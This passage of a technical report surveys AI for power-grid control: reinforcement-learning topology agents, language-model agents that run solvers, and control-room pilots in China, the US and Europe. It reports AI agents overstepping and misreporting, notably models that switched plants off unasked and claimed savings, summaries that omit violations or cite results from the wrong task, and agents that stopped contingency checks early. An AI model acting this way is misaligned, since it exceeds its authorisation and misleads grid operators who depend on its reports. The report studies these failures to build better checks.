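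Other results from 2020 were less favorable to machine learning. Second place in the adaptability track, with 49 points, went to a program that used no machine learning and instead simulated a fixed list of 200 switching actions. Nine of the 24 weeks in one track and seven in the other went unfinished, and no agent earned any of the points for lower costs. Another Baidu agent, trained without the opponent, scored 58 on the task it had trained on and 19 when the opponent was switching lines off.

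Later rounds of the competition added batteries and more renewable power. The 2022 grid had 186 lines and 62 generators, according to *Think Twice, Act Once* (2025). An agent that searched several actions ahead won that year, and a PPO agent supported by expert rules won in 2023.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

On small grids, the problem is close to solved. Zetto and colleagues returned to the 14-substation grid with a method modelled on AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go. When a line's load passes 98% of its limit, the program builds a tree of possible futures. It simulates an action, follows the grid to the next critical moment, tries another action there, and repeats this up to 250 times. At each branch it picks the action with the highest value of

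Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Q is the action's average reward so far, P is the probability the policy gives it, N is the number of trials from this state, n is the number of trials of this action, and c is a constant. The second term steers the search towards actions it has tried less often. If c is 1, P is 0.1 and N is 100, an untried action gets a bonus of 1, while one tried nine times gets 0.1. The network then learns from the action whose branch survived longest.

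The best version kept the grid running for 98.4% of a simulated 28 days, compared with 91.8% for a strong PPO agent and 10.5% for doing nothing. These figures are averages of each run's best result during training, so they somewhat overstate how well all the trained agents would perform in service.

Dogoulis and Cordy (2026), in *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, tested a less compute-intensive method on grids of three sizes. A surrogate model predicts the highest line load after each possible action. The agent chooses only from the few hundred actions with the lowest predicted loads, or from 64 on the smallest grid. The table compares its results with those of Marchesini and colleagues. Each figure is the share of the test period that the grid survived.

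| Test | Substations | Period | PPO alone | Best result with added rules, search or prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marchesini and colleagues | 14 | Month | 74% | 99% |
| Marchesini and colleagues | 36, with random line losses | Month | 6% | 29% |
| Marchesini and colleagues | 118, with random line losses | Month | 4% | 28% |
| Zetto and colleagues | 14 | 28 days | 40% | 98% |
| Dogoulis and Cordy | 14 | Week | 83% | 100% |
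| Dogoulis and Cordy | 36 | Week | 69% | 88% |
| Dogoulis and Cordy | 118, with an opponent | Week | 6% | 36% |

The tests differ too much to rank the methods across rows, but within each study the results fall sharply on the harder grids. The 36% in the last row, about two and a half days, is for an agent adapted from the winner of the 2023 competition. Dogoulis and Cordy's own method lasted a day and a half, but they used only five test weeks, so the exact figures are uncertain. Their test is harsher than the N-1 rule because the opponent can disconnect up to three lines in one step. Marchesini and colleagues limited training to 48 hours on ordinary processors and gave their agents only 50 preselected actions, so a better-funded team might do better.

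The work closest to real operation uses no machine learning. Westerbeck and Hilfrich, of Elia Group, which owns grid companies in Belgium and Germany, use a program to search for remedies on two real European grids. The larger grid has 1,526 lines and other branches, and about 10¹⁹ candidate arrangements. The program changes and recombines arrangements at random, tests them with a simplified power flow on a graphics processor, and keeps the best of each type. It tested 768,064 candidates in three minutes. It then checks the most promising ones with a full calculation, and the whole run takes less than 15 minutes.

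The program reduced the total overload after single failures from 1,269 to 160 MW on the larger grid and from 2,637 to 905 MW on the smaller one. Redispatch would have to remove the rest. Each result covers one moment on one past day, and other moments gave very different results. Planners at two grid companies are now testing the program for day-ahead work, where it only gives advice.

### What rules, learning and simulation each add

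Strong agents for real-time control mostly follow the same routine. If no line is close to its limit, the agent follows an expert rule and either does nothing or returns the substations to their normal arrangement. If a line is close, the policy ranks the actions, the simulator tests the top few, and the agent carries out the one with the best simulated result. Operators work in much the same way. In the 2020 competition, the top ten teams in both tracks simulated actions before choosing one.

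When researchers remove parts of these systems to measure what each contributes, the expert rules make the largest difference. In tests by Marchesini and colleagues, a rule to do nothing below 95% load raised PPO from 74% to 99% on the small grid, and raised DQN, an older learning method, from 7% to 86%. On the 118-substation grid with random line losses, the do-nothing rule raised PPO from 4% to 18%, and adding a rule to restore the normal arrangement raised it to 28%. Without these rules, an agent has to learn that most of the thousands of steps need no action, and every needless action can cause trouble.

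Learning adds a smaller improvement. The Huawei team in the 2020 competition started with an expert program that scored 40 to 45 points. A network that imitated it scored 40, and reinforcement learning then raised the score to nearly 50. The organisers attribute the gain to better planning over several steps.

No study here removes the simulation check from an otherwise strong agent, so the check's contribution is harder to isolate. Dogoulis and Cordy offer some indirect evidence. A program that simulated every action one step ahead and took the best one beat PPO on both smaller grids, without any learning. Their agent came within 6% of that program's reward on 36 substations and needed 0.9 milliseconds per step instead of 184. But even 184 milliseconds is negligible when the next decision is five minutes away. The time saved matters more if the agent has to compare long sequences of actions,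 or test every contingency after each action.

The check matters even more when the first search uses a simplified model. On one of Westerbeck and colleagues' grids, only 16.9% of the candidates passed the full calculation. About a quarter failed because the overloads were worse than the simplified model had predicted, and for many others the full calculation found no solution, perhaps because the voltage would have collapsed.

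Simpler designs did as well or better in Zetto and colleagues' tests. A reward of 1 for each step survived and 0 for failure gave 98.4%, while a reward that combined several goals gave about 56%. Removing the policy's guidance from the tree search hardly changed the result (7,220 steps instead of 7,250) and made training faster. Zetto and colleagues suggest that the skill may come more from the search and the expert rules than from the learned policy. The 2020 runner-up and the Elia Group program are consistent with this.

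### Comparisons with operators and optimisers

None of these studies put an agent and experienced operators through the same events. The claim of "super-human" play comes from the 2020 competition. After the opponent disconnected a major line during a simulated December morning, Baidu's agent took 20 actions in four hours, some in sequences of three to five. The organisers called this super-human because operators find it hard to study combinations of more than three actions. No operator played the scenario, so the comparison rests on a guess, though a reasonable one, about what people can do. The agent later failed after another disconnection, which the organisers thought a person could probably have handled.

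A fair comparison would give both sides the same grid, information, time limit and permitted actions, over enough scenarios to even out luck. It would count violations of the N-1 rule, customers cut off and money spent. It would also need operators who already know the competition's test grid, since newcomers to it would be at a disadvantage. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020), which argues for assisting operators rather than replacing them, notes that an operator can need months to learn a different system.

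AI agents compare better with conventional optimisers in one narrow area, managing congestion in low-voltage grids. In *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Congestion Management in Low-Voltage Grids*, Hoppe, Bouchkati and colleagues (2026) simulated a real low-voltage grid in northern Germany with many future solar panels, electric cars and heat pumps. Their agent could measure and control only 10% of the nodes. It removed 98.9% of the total violation of limits and cut back less than twice as much power as an optimal power flow calculation that used data on the whole grid. The comparison was uneven, but it gives a rough idea of how much more power is cut back when measurements are missing.

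No solver finds the optimal topology actions for a large grid in useful time, so nobody knows how far the agents fall short of the optimum. Westerbeck and colleagues compare their results with the grid before any switching, but not with the plans that planners make by hand, a task that takes about 45 minutes in Germany and less than 30 in Belgium. The trials at the two grid companies could supply that comparison.

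### What the simulators leave out

An agent can only learn from what its simulator contains. In the 2020 competition, agents saw the complete and correct state of the grid at every step, but *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) notes that gaps and errors in the data are common in real networks.

Hoppe and colleagues measured part of this gap. Ordinary measurement noise hardly mattered, and the agent still removed 98.8% of the violation. Errors in the grid model mattered more. When they trained the agent on a model whose line data were typically off by 5% and tested it on the correct grid, it removed only 79.6%. Violations remained in 301 cases instead of 60, partly because the program that decides whether to act missed 9.2% of the problems instead of 0.3%. They did not test complete meter failures or incorrectly recorded switch positions.

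The competition simulator also simplifies time. It calculates a steady state every five minutes and disconnects a line after a set number of overloaded steps. Real protection devices act far faster, on settings that operators may not know. The whole Iberian collapse took less time than the interval between two steps. Zetto and colleagues' agent learned fastest when its only input was line loads, probably because overloads cause most of the trouble on that test grid. An agent with only that input would have had no direct sign of the voltage trouble in Spain.

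Switching is also easier in simulation than on a real grid. A simulated substation changes to its new arrangement in one step, and any connection can go to either busbar. Marchesini and colleagues point out that real substations don't allow every combination. A single rearrangement in the Elia Group program can involve dozens of separate moves, and a crew or a remote command has to complete each one. Real operators also have to coordinate with neighbouring operators, but the standard test grids don't include neighbours who are switching at the same time.

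Survival is a weak measure of safety as well. The simulator removes lines at random and does not test every possible loss, so an agent could break the N-1 rule every day and still survive a month if no critical line failed. *Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions* (2024) compares a greedy rule-based agent with one that takes the N-1 rule into account. In its tests, unplanned outages hurt both agents, but the greedy one far more.

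The simulation ends in failure as soon as any customer loses power. It would have treated the deliberate load shedding in Ohio in 2022 as a blackout, so an agent trained in it learns to avoid load shedding but not when to use it.

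## Language-model agents that run grid software

Language-model agents can attempt to read an outage request, look up a procedure or answer a question their developers did not foresee. An agent trained in a simulated grid takes in measurements and picks switching actions, but it can't do any of these tasks. A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. In an agent, it plans a task and calls software tools, such as a power-flow program, to do it. Most language-model agents for the grid are research prototypes that only give advice, although some control rooms already use them.

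### One request from question to reply

Take the city from the two-line example, where each line can carry 100 MW. An operator asks the agent whether a crew can repair the first line tomorrow afternoon. The request might then go through these steps:

1. The language model works out which line, which hours and which version of the grid data the question refers to. If a detail is missing, it asks.
2. A search program looks through the grid company's procedures and adds the best-matching passages to the model's input. Suppose it finds a rule that a city may depend on one line only if the other can return to service within 30 minutes.
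3. The model writes a plan: load tomorrow's forecast, remove the first line, run a power flow for each hour, and then test the loss of the second line.
4. The model requests each calculation in a fixed format that names the program, the line and the hour. Ordinary software checks that the line exists and that the agent may use the program, then runs the solver. At the forecast peak of 90 MW, the solver puts all 90 MW on the second line.
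5. More software checks that the solver found a solution, that generation equals consumption plus losses, and that every hour in the plan has a result.
6. The model writes the reply. The second line would run at 90% of its limit, but the city would lose its supply if that line failed. The outage request does not say how fast the crew could restore the first line, so the operator has to phone and ask.

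The model reads each result before it chooses the next step, so a difficult case can take many rounds.

Developers call step 2 retrieval-augmented generation. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the voltage at one point has been 106.2% of nominal for 90 seconds. The search finds a clause that requires the operator to cut back local generation after 60 seconds above 105%. The model answers from that clause and cites it. Without the clause, it would have to rely on its training text, which might contain another country's rule.

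Finding the right evidence is still hard for these models. *PowerBench* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested them with 300 questions about a collection of 761 devices, 13 million hourly measurements and almost 25,000 documents. The best model answered 74.2% correctly.

The plan in step 3 is a good point for a person to intervene. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026) describes a design at the French grid company RTE in which the user approves the plan before the agent runs it. A mistake is easy to correct at that point, before the solver has produced accurate numbers for the wrong case.

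### Why the solver produces the numbers

A language model writes one piece of text at a time. If w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on are the pieces, the model gives a whole text the probability

p(w) = p(w₁) · p(w₂ | w₁) · p(w₃ | w₁, w₂) · …

Each factor is the probability of the next piece of text, given everything before it. Training raises the probability of text that people wrote. The formula does not require the power flowing into a node to equal the power flowing out, so the model can report a wrong flow as fluently as a correct one.

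Rojas and colleagues measured the difference on four standard test grids. They randomly changed the loads and generator settings 40 times per grid so the models could not reproduce a published solution. Each model had to give the voltages and flows, once from the grid data alone and once with a solver. The table shows the average error in the line flows, in megawatts.

| | 14 nodes | 30 nodes | 57 nodes | 118 nodes |
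|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | 5.2 | 10.9 | 31.1 | 67.8 |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 2.3 | 7.3 | 31.8 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 3.1 | 6.4 | 40.6 | 98.8 |
| Each model with a solver | under 0.003 | under 0.003 | under 0.003 | under 0.003 |

On the 118-node grid, the flows that the models gave without the solver missed the power balance by an average of 61 to 95 MW per node. Their voltages were within 1% of the correct values on average, so an operator who glanced at the voltages would have seen nothing wrong. In the last row, the solver did the calculation, so the tiny errors show that the models called it correctly and copied its results accurately.

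Newer models are much better at mathematics and may narrow this gap. But a solver also gives the same result every time for the same input, and engineers can inspect its assumptions. Its results can still be wrong if the input is wrong, as happened with the calculations before the Spanish blackout.

The language model is also much slower than the grid software it runs. *Integrating Agentic Artificial Intelligence with High-Performance Computing for Grid Planning* (Konjicija and Peleš, 2026) puts one call to a language model at 20 to 30 seconds and one power-flow calculation at 0.02 seconds. These agents therefore don't speed up the calculations, but they can save time on the work around them, such as setting up cases, choosing programs and reading results. That may help with an overload that develops slowly, but not with a collapse as fast as Spain's.

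### GridMind, eGridGPT and two European designs

GridMind, from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, has one agent for least-cost dispatch and another for contingencies. Both work from a shared record of the grid and of every change the user has made. *GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025) tests the system with six language models on standard grids of up to 300 nodes. All six models solved the dispatch of the 118-node grid every time.

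The models agreed less on contingency analysis. When Jin and colleagues asked six models for the five most critical lines, five gave the same list and a worst overload of 137%. GPT-5 Mini's list differed by one line, and it reported a worst overload of 165%. All six used the same solver, so the difference presumably came from what the model had the solver calculate or how it ranked the results. There was no reference answer to show which was right.

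One of GridMind's sample replies shows another weak point. It gives a total consumption of 4,242 MW and a total generation of 3,868 MW, which is physically impossible. The agent pointed out the 374 MW gap and suggested some causes, but an operator in a hurry would have had to work out the real one, which is probably harmless. The software's summary lists 53 generators, while the test grid has 54, so the total may have left one out. Kibaek Kim, one of the developers, says in Argonne National Laboratory's *GridMind* that the system "doesn't replace operators".

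eGridGPT, from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, tries out the language model's suggestions on a digital twin, a simulated copy of the grid that receives real measurements. A person then reviews them. According to Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, the published design describes both checks but no mechanism that blocks an action if someone skips them.

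Mylonas and colleagues built an agent on a model of the Greek transmission grid with 35 nodes and 46 lines. The agent's language model is not supposed to write numbers. It refers to each solver result by a label, and ordinary software fills in the value, unit and time. If the language model writes a number anyway, the software withholds the reply and shows a plain summary of the results instead. With a small language model, the agent completed 93.7% of 590 test runs. When the researchers removed the checking software, only 39.2% of the answers contained numbers that the results supported.

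The labels guarantee where a number came from, but the model can still pick the wrong result or explain it badly, because it writes the text around the numbers. The test was also fairly repetitive, since all twelve multi-step tasks used the same two tools in the same order.

RTE's design connects agents to the company's own simulation software through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking language models to other programs. The design offers 34 tools, each covering a whole task such as an N-1 analysis, because a long list of small functions makes it harder for the model to choose. The software also keeps the grid in memory between calls and filters long results before passing them to the model. In early tests, the agent completed an N-1 analysis on grids of realistic size, but Picault and Goubet have yet to measure how often it succeeds.

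### The Oak Ridge study

The most systematic test of where such agents fail comes from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States and the University of Sarajevo. In *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Power Systems*, Tsybina, Konjicija and Peles (2026) reviewed five earlier grid agents, only one of which had public code and data, and then built a prototype with the features these agents share. They planned 480 runs, with 10 attempts at each combination of 2 language models, 6 levels of difficulty and 4 grid sizes.

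The Oak Ridge team also built harder test grids. They argue that the standard grids in GridMind's tests have practically unlimited line capacity, so almost any dispatch works. In GridMind's sample reply, the most heavily loaded line runs at 4% of its limit, which supports this. The team cut a standard grid to 100 nodes, gave its lines and generators realistic limits, and joined copies of it to make grids of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 nodes.

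A task's level is the number of operations the agent has to perform in sequence, each using the previous one's result. The table gives the number of successful attempts, which was the same on the 100-node and 1,000-node grids.

| Level | Task | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find every node that can supply a new 100 MW load | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 2 | Check at every node whether a new generator could deliver its full active and reactive power together | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
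| 3 | Add a 50 MW load and test all single failures near it | None | None |
| 4 | Find the smallest reserve on running plants that still covers any single failure | None | None |
| 5 | Add the load and test all pairs of failures near it | None | None |
| 6 | Do the same and propose remedies in a set order of priority | None | None |

On the two larger grids, the agent returned no results at any level.

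The failures on large grids were software faults. For each node it tested, the program copied the entire grid and searched through long lists, so the work grew with the square of the number of nodes. The program also described every piece of equipment to the language model, which was more text than the model could take in. The team has since fixed both faults, and a newer version responds to the first two levels on 10,000 nodes but still runs out of memory at 100,000.

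A reasoning error and a flaw in the program's cache of earlier results together caused DeepSeek's five failures at level 1. The task specified a load of 100 MW of active power and 10 megavars of reactive power, but the model left out the reactive power. It detected the error and requested a corrected calculation. The cache did not take reactive power into account, so the program treated the corrected request as a repeat and returned the old, wrong results. The model kept trying to correct them, and on the 100-node grid the failed attempts used roughly twice as much text as the successful ones.

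The agents also made errors unrelated to the software. When they went beyond the task, for example to pick the cheapest option or recommend a course of action, their conclusions did not match the solver's numbers. This happened with both models and on every grid they solved. An operator would probably read the recommendation first, so this may be the study's most worrying result.

The failures from level 3 upwards are harder to classify. GPT-5.4 tried to work out what counts as a contingency and never sent one to the solver. DeepSeek added the new load and once listed the contingencies to test, but got no further. The team blames the prototype's lack of ready-made functions and background knowledge. GridMind, RTE's software and every energy management system have a tool that runs a whole N-1 analysis in one call, so an agent in a control room could call that tool instead of assembling the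 list itself. Level 6, which no attempt reached, is closer to an operator's judgement because the agent has to choose between changing a transformer setting, redispatching generation, switching a line and cutting off load.

The study shows that an agent can fail at any step between the question and the reply, and that a better language model would fix only some of those steps. It provides little evidence about real-time operation because its tasks come from planning, where engineers decide what to connect and where. These tasks involve no live measurements, alarms or deadlines, so even a perfect score would not have shown that the agent could handle a shift. The team tested two models in one prototype, so the failures do not establish a limit for newer models.

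### Later tests and newer models

Repairing a grid already outside its limits is closer to an operator's work. In their July 2026 tutorial, Rojas and colleagues gave an agent 39 cases on grids of 14, 30 and 57 nodes. Most of the cases involved line outages, overloads, bad voltages or a power flow with no solution. The agent proposed an action, ran the solver, checked the remaining violations and tried again.

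The agent fully repaired 17 of the 39 cases and reduced total violations by 52.3%, from 497 to 237. The same language model, with a single attempt and no solver, repaired three cases. The agent's success fell as the grids got larger, from 8 of 13 cases on the smallest to 3 of 13 on the largest, where it often ran out of permitted steps. The agent was allowed to cut off customers, and a case could count as repaired even if it had done so. The agent used GPT-4o, which is more than two years old.

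Newer models do far better on a related task. Operators who see a power flow without a solution usually phone an engineer, and Mansutti, Pomarico and colleagues (2026), in *RestoreBench*, tested whether an agent could do part of that engineer's job. They raised the load in one area until the plants ran out of reactive power and the solver failed. The agent could change generator voltages, switch capacitors and reactors, and adjust transformers, with at most ten moves. On an 89-node grid with 46 cases, the success rates were:

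| Model | Fixed list of moves, no feedback | Agent with solver tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.6% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 50.0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.8% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 30.4% | 63.0% |

Splitting the work among three cooperating agents did not help. It doubled the cost for the best models. DeepSeek's success rate fell to 15.2%, mainly because the model often failed to return its answer in the required format.

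The perfect scores are partly due to one of the tools, which tries up to 12 moves with the solver and ranks them. The instructions tell the agent to call this tool first and propose the best move. Agents trained by reinforcement learning similarly rely heavily on search and expert rules. Every case also had a known solution and the same kind of cause, so the agent never had to find an error in the data. A repaired case could still have voltages outside their normal range. Mansutti and colleagues ran each case only once per model.

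Two months after the first Oak Ridge study, Konjicija and Peleš published a test of the prototype's successor with four models on a 200-node grid based on part of Illinois. In one trick task, the agent had to lower costs by adjusting the output of the power plants, which was already optimal. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 correctly reported no improvement. GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro reported savings of 37% and 35%, but they had switched plants off without being asked to. The grid had plenty of spare capacity on running plants, but switching some off reduced this reserve, which a grid company might need after a failure.

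In another task, the agents had to find the most critical single line outages. All four models found the one that raised costs most, by 21.6%. But two outages left the grid with no permitted dispatch, which can mean a blackout. Claude missed both, and the other three models each missed one. The agents had picked lines to test from a ranked list and stopped too early. Ordinary contingency software would have avoided this mistake because it tests every line. Letting a language model decide which cases to calculate can remove a safeguard that control rooms already have.

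The company Grid Agents ran the test with the most recent models, on its own product. *An Agentic Framework for Automated Power System Studies and Grid Connection Assessment* (Huang, Kapoor and Louise, 2026) uses 519 tasks on grids of up to 9,241 nodes. The company's agent scored higher and worked faster than a general coding agent with GPT-6.1 Sol, and it also beat GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1 when those models had no tools. Its lead was largest on the biggest grids, which fits the Oak Ridge finding that size is mostly a software problem. However, the company has an interest in the result, and none of the tasks requires a study with several stages.

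### Checking an agent's account of its work

After a task, an agent usually writes a summary of what it did. The language model generates this summary as it does any other text, and the summary can be wrong even when every calculation was right. For example, the 37% saving that GLM-5.1 reported was a real solver result, but for a different task.

Rojas and colleagues warn that an agent can also omit a violation or overstate how valid a result is, even when the solver ran correctly. It might not mention an obstacle, such as a missing file. If that file listed a neighbouring company's outages for the day, the agent might run its study with those lines still in service. The solver would still find a solution, and the reply would look complete.

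The better tests therefore ignore the agent's summary. Rojas and colleagues ran the solver again on the grid the agent left behind and counted the violations, so a false report of success earned nothing. Huang and colleagues replay the agent's tool calls, because the right number can also come from memory or from a study of the wrong grid. Their score is

E = 0.25c + 0.25A + 0.5P

Here c measures how close the numbers are, A is the share of correct answers, and P is the share of tasks with both a correct answer and a record of the right study on the right grid. An agent that answered every task correctly but never ran the required studies would score 0.5.

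Grid companies can build similar checks into the software around an agent. In the Greek design, missing measurements are never replaced with zeros, and a power flow without a solution is shown as unavailable rather than free of violations. Counting the results would also have helped in the Illinois test. That grid has 246 lines and transformers, so a complete check of single outages must contain 246 results, and a program can flag any that are missing before an operator reads the reply.

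## What AI does in working control rooms

Most of the agents described so far have run only on test grids, but some grid companies now use AI in working control rooms. Public accounts from China, North America and Europe mostly describe tools that help a human operator, who still gives the order to switch a line or stop a power plant. The clearest exception is in Xinchang, a county in the Chinese province of Zhejiang, where an AI agent itself sent commands to equipment in June 2026.

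### The Xinchang pilot

State Grid Zhejiang, the province's grid company, trained the agent by reinforcement learning and is testing it on Xinchang's distribution grid. Xinhua's *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation* (2026) reports that on 12 June temperatures rose, solar output surged and power began to flow in reverse. The agent issued commands to halt hydropower units and automatically changed the operation of two 35-kilovolt and three 10-kilovolt lines, which ended the reverse flow.

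Reverse flow occurs when a local grid produces more power than it consumes. Suppose the county consumes 40 MW while its solar panels produce 35 MW and its hydropower plants 15 MW. The surplus 10 MW flows up into the higher-voltage grid, through equipment that may be designed to carry power the other way. Cutting hydropower output by 10 MW removes the surplus. Switching lines to connect more customers to the area can also help. The agent therefore combined redispatch with topology actions, two of an operator's main remedies.

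Of the deployments described here, this pilot comes closest to replacing an operator, because the agent detected a problem, chose a remedy and carried it out. But the problem was fairly easy, because solar output usually climbs over minutes or hours and is partly predictable. An operator would probably have had time to approve the same actions. The pilot therefore shows that a grid company was willing to let an AI act, but it doesn't show that the situation required this. Stopping a hydropower unit is also low-risk, since the unit can usually restart quickly. Switching lines is riskier, because a mistake can overload another line or cut off customers.

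Xinhua's short report contains nothing about supervision or limits, and no fuller account appears to be public. It is unclear whether an operator was watching and could have stopped the agent, so the pilot could be supervised or unsupervised automatic operation. It is also unclear which equipment the agent may control, whether separate software checked its commands, how often it has acted, and whether it has ever acted wrongly. The agent may not have stopped the hydropower units directly, because the plants' own staff could have received its commands and stopped the units by hand.

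### Chinese systems that leave the order to people

In Hangzhou, the capital of the same province, the grid company developed an agent called Guangqing. *电网调度效率提升三倍，供电能力提升近两成 迎峰度夏，杭州来了位AI调度员* (张, 张 and 张, 2026), a *Zhejiang Daily* report, describes how operators used it on 6 August, the city's 24th hot day in a row. Demand in one district was climbing, and a 220-kilovolt substation was at risk of overload. The shift leader, Mo Yajun, typed the problem into a computer, and Guangqing returned a map of the load, an analysis and a plan for supplying part of the district by another route. Mo explained that the operators issue their orders on the basis of such plans, so Guangqing gives advice, in the terms used here.

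A *People's Daily* report on the same system gives a different impression. According to 刘 (2026), in *杭州推动人工智能融入电网业务 新“员工”助力迎峰保供*, the agent assessed the load within a minute and the dispatch strategy took effect at the same time, with no mention of an operator between the plan and the equipment. Mo's version is more credible because it comes from a person who gives the orders. A journalist can make advice look like automatic operation by leaving out the operator, so the Xinchang example, which rests on a single short news report, also calls for caution.

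Guangqing does act by itself in one respect. When the voltage dips briefly, which can stop sensitive factory machines, the agent traces the probable cause and texts the local repair staff, who sometimes phone the affected company before it has reported anything. A mistaken text leads only to an unnecessary phone call, so the grid company has little reason to make an operator approve each one.

A similar agent has been on trial since February 2026 in Xiong'an, a new city in Hebei province. The local grid company built it with a maker of control systems. 李 (2026) reports in the *Hebei Daily* article *雄安有个“电力智能管家”* that it forecasts the state of the grid over 48 hours and scores overall risk, voltage, loading and equipment health. If the load jumps at a point on the grid, that point flashes on the operator's map and turns from blue to red as the problem worsens.

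After a fault, the Xiong'an agent drafts several plans for supplying the affected customers through other lines. It compares them by the number of switches to operate, the resulting line loads, the remaining risk and whether the protection settings still suit the new arrangement. The plans rely first on the high-voltage grid, then on changes in the distribution grid, and last on emergency generators. Each instruction must pass a safety-rule check and needs an operator's confirmation, and the software logs every step. This is approval or something close to it, since it is unclear whether confirming an instruction also sends it to the equipment.

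Qihang, software used in the city of Jiaxing, takes over more of the work around the operator's decision. China Daily describes an operator who used it to deal with a tripped line on 30 July 2025, a few hours after a typhoon reached the coast. The software detects faults, prepares switching tickets at a click, sends work orders to crews and makes phone calls with an artificial voice. The operator still decides what to do about the fault. Automating phone calls could save time that a faster power-flow program cannot, although it is unclear from China Daily's account which calls Qihang makes without an operator.

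Two other Chinese systems are less directly involved in the control-room operator's work. The Yalong River Hydropower Development Company launched an AI model in July 2026 for its hydropower, wind and solar plants in Sichuan. The model estimates how much rainwater will reach the reservoirs and when, combines this with forecasts of sun, wind and demand, and proposes several operating plans. When strong sun and wind are forecast, for example, it suggests generating less hydropower. Zhou Yu, the model's technical lead, told 新华社, in *给千万千瓦级清洁能源基地配上AI“指挥官”* (2026), that staff still make the final decision. However, these staff schedule plants for a power producer, while the grid company is responsible for keeping the grid within its limits.

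The other system, Yudian, is a surrogate model from the research institute of the grid operator China Southern Power Grid. It is used for the grid of Yunnan province, where *向绿、向智、向新* (贾, 2026) puts the share of renewables at 70%. Yudian generates and analyses possible future states of the grid, partly to catch cases that people would overlook, but it does not issue orders.

### North America

ERCOT, the Texas grid company, uses AI mainly for forecasting. As of August 2025, it had two tools in service. One predicts how much energy the state's batteries hold, and the other predicts the consumption of large customers that can change their demand at short notice. Both update every hour, forecasting two hours ahead in five-minute steps and a day and a week ahead in hourly steps. The main forecast averages the results of seven machine-learning models, and a separate neural network adds a forecast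 for some extreme weather.

Such a forecast can change an operator's decision even though it doesn't recommend one. A battery rated at 100 MW with 50 MWh left can run at full power for only half an hour. An operator who expects the battery to cover a two-hour evening peak needs to know this by the afternoon. The battery tool gives a figure for each battery as well as a total.

ERCOT listed language models that would suggest emergency actions, including load shedding, only as a possible future use. The obstacles it named included incomplete and scattered data, a shortage of staff who can build such tools, and security rules that restrict cloud computing. It also attributed slow adoption partly to the difficulty of explaining what the models do.

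PJM, which runs the transmission grid in all or part of 13 US states and the District of Columbia, has published a rare list of AI projects that it dropped. One project dealt with outage requests, which staff read to find out whether a crew will energise new equipment. Reading them is slow and leads to errors. Walter, Cabezas and colleagues (2024) report in *Insights from PJM Interconnection’s Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* that a trained model could sort the requests, but that each company's texts needed different preparation. PJM judged the process too complex for daily use and left the decision to people.

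Another project detected unusual patterns in electricity demand. When a storm crossed the region, staff could follow its path in the data, but the program didn't tell them what to do. Another sign of a storm is of little use to operators whose screens are already full of alarms. PJM stopped that project as well.

PJM also tested AI on load shedding, or deliberately disconnecting customers, which is one of the most serious decisions an operator makes. As reliability coordinator during the Ohio storm of 2022, PJM ordered load shedding to prevent a cascade. Its procedures are designed for one contingency that overloads one element, but that day the grid had 16 transmission lines or other elements out of service and 10 dangerous contingencies. Researchers later developed a method that calculates how much load to shed to relieve several overloads together and uses machine learning to offer alternative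 groups of customers to disconnect. The tests succeeded, but people at PJM concluded in an internal discussion that an operator would have to verify any such plan before the company issued it.

A more modest tool, a chatbot that searches PJM's public manuals and market rules, did better. After some PJM staff had used it for several months, Walter and colleagues judged it imperfect but potentially a large help. These results date from 2024, before the current generation of language models, so some of the dropped projects might succeed today. Sorting outage requests is a good candidate because newer models need far less text preparation.

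Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and Amazon are at an earlier stage. They are testing AI that combines learned patterns with explicit knowledge of grid physics, on cases such as wildfires, hurricanes and cyberattacks. According to the laboratory's announcement, carried by AZoM, the tests take place in the laboratory's own operations centre, so no customer's supply depends on them. The partners aim to sort information for operators without overwhelming them.

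In arguing for the project, Todd Hay, a researcher at the laboratory, notes that people cannot match the speed of data centres, whose demand can change sharply within tens of milliseconds. Hay still wants tools that inform a person's decision. AI could help an operator keep enough reserve before a swing in demand, but only automatic equipment can respond during it.

Wilden (2026) reports in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* that AI supports demand forecasts at US power companies more widely and helps them decide which equipment to maintain first. Results that are uneven or impossible to audit hold back broader use. One expert told Wilden that most of these companies could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. Such a company would struggle to investigate a wrong switching command, which is a good reason to begin with forecasts.

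### Europe

The Fraunhofer institute IOSB-AST in Germany has developed an AI agent for control rooms that runs fixed analysis programs for the operator. In its pilots, the agent can only read data, so Haufe classes it as an assistant in practice, although it is called an agent. If it misunderstands a question, it cannot open a switch itself, but its wrong answer could lead the operator to open one.

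AI agents with write access are appearing first in the planning office. In a pilot at a German distribution grid company, an AI reads documents for new construction projects, including scanned site plans. It requests missing documents without human approval. It also copies information into the planning records, and the company's staff check the results. An error there can mislead an engineer, but staff have a chance to correct it before construction begins, whereas commands from a control room take effect at once.

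The two examples from European transmission companies (RTE's language-model agents and the Elia Group's search program for topology actions) are also advisory. People see the proposals long before anyone switches a line, so neither project provides evidence about an AI working under the time pressure of a shift.

These differences are not a reliable measure of which region is ahead. PJM described its failures to other engineers, while the Chinese accounts are mostly state media reports and cover only successes. Chinese grid companies also have a reason to publicise such projects, because the government adopted a plan in 2026 to substantially increase the energy sector's use of AI by 2030.

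### How much the reported gains are worth

The table lists the systems in use or on trial for which someone has reported a result, with the source of each figure.

| System | Grid level and task | Who gives the order | Reported result | Who reported it |
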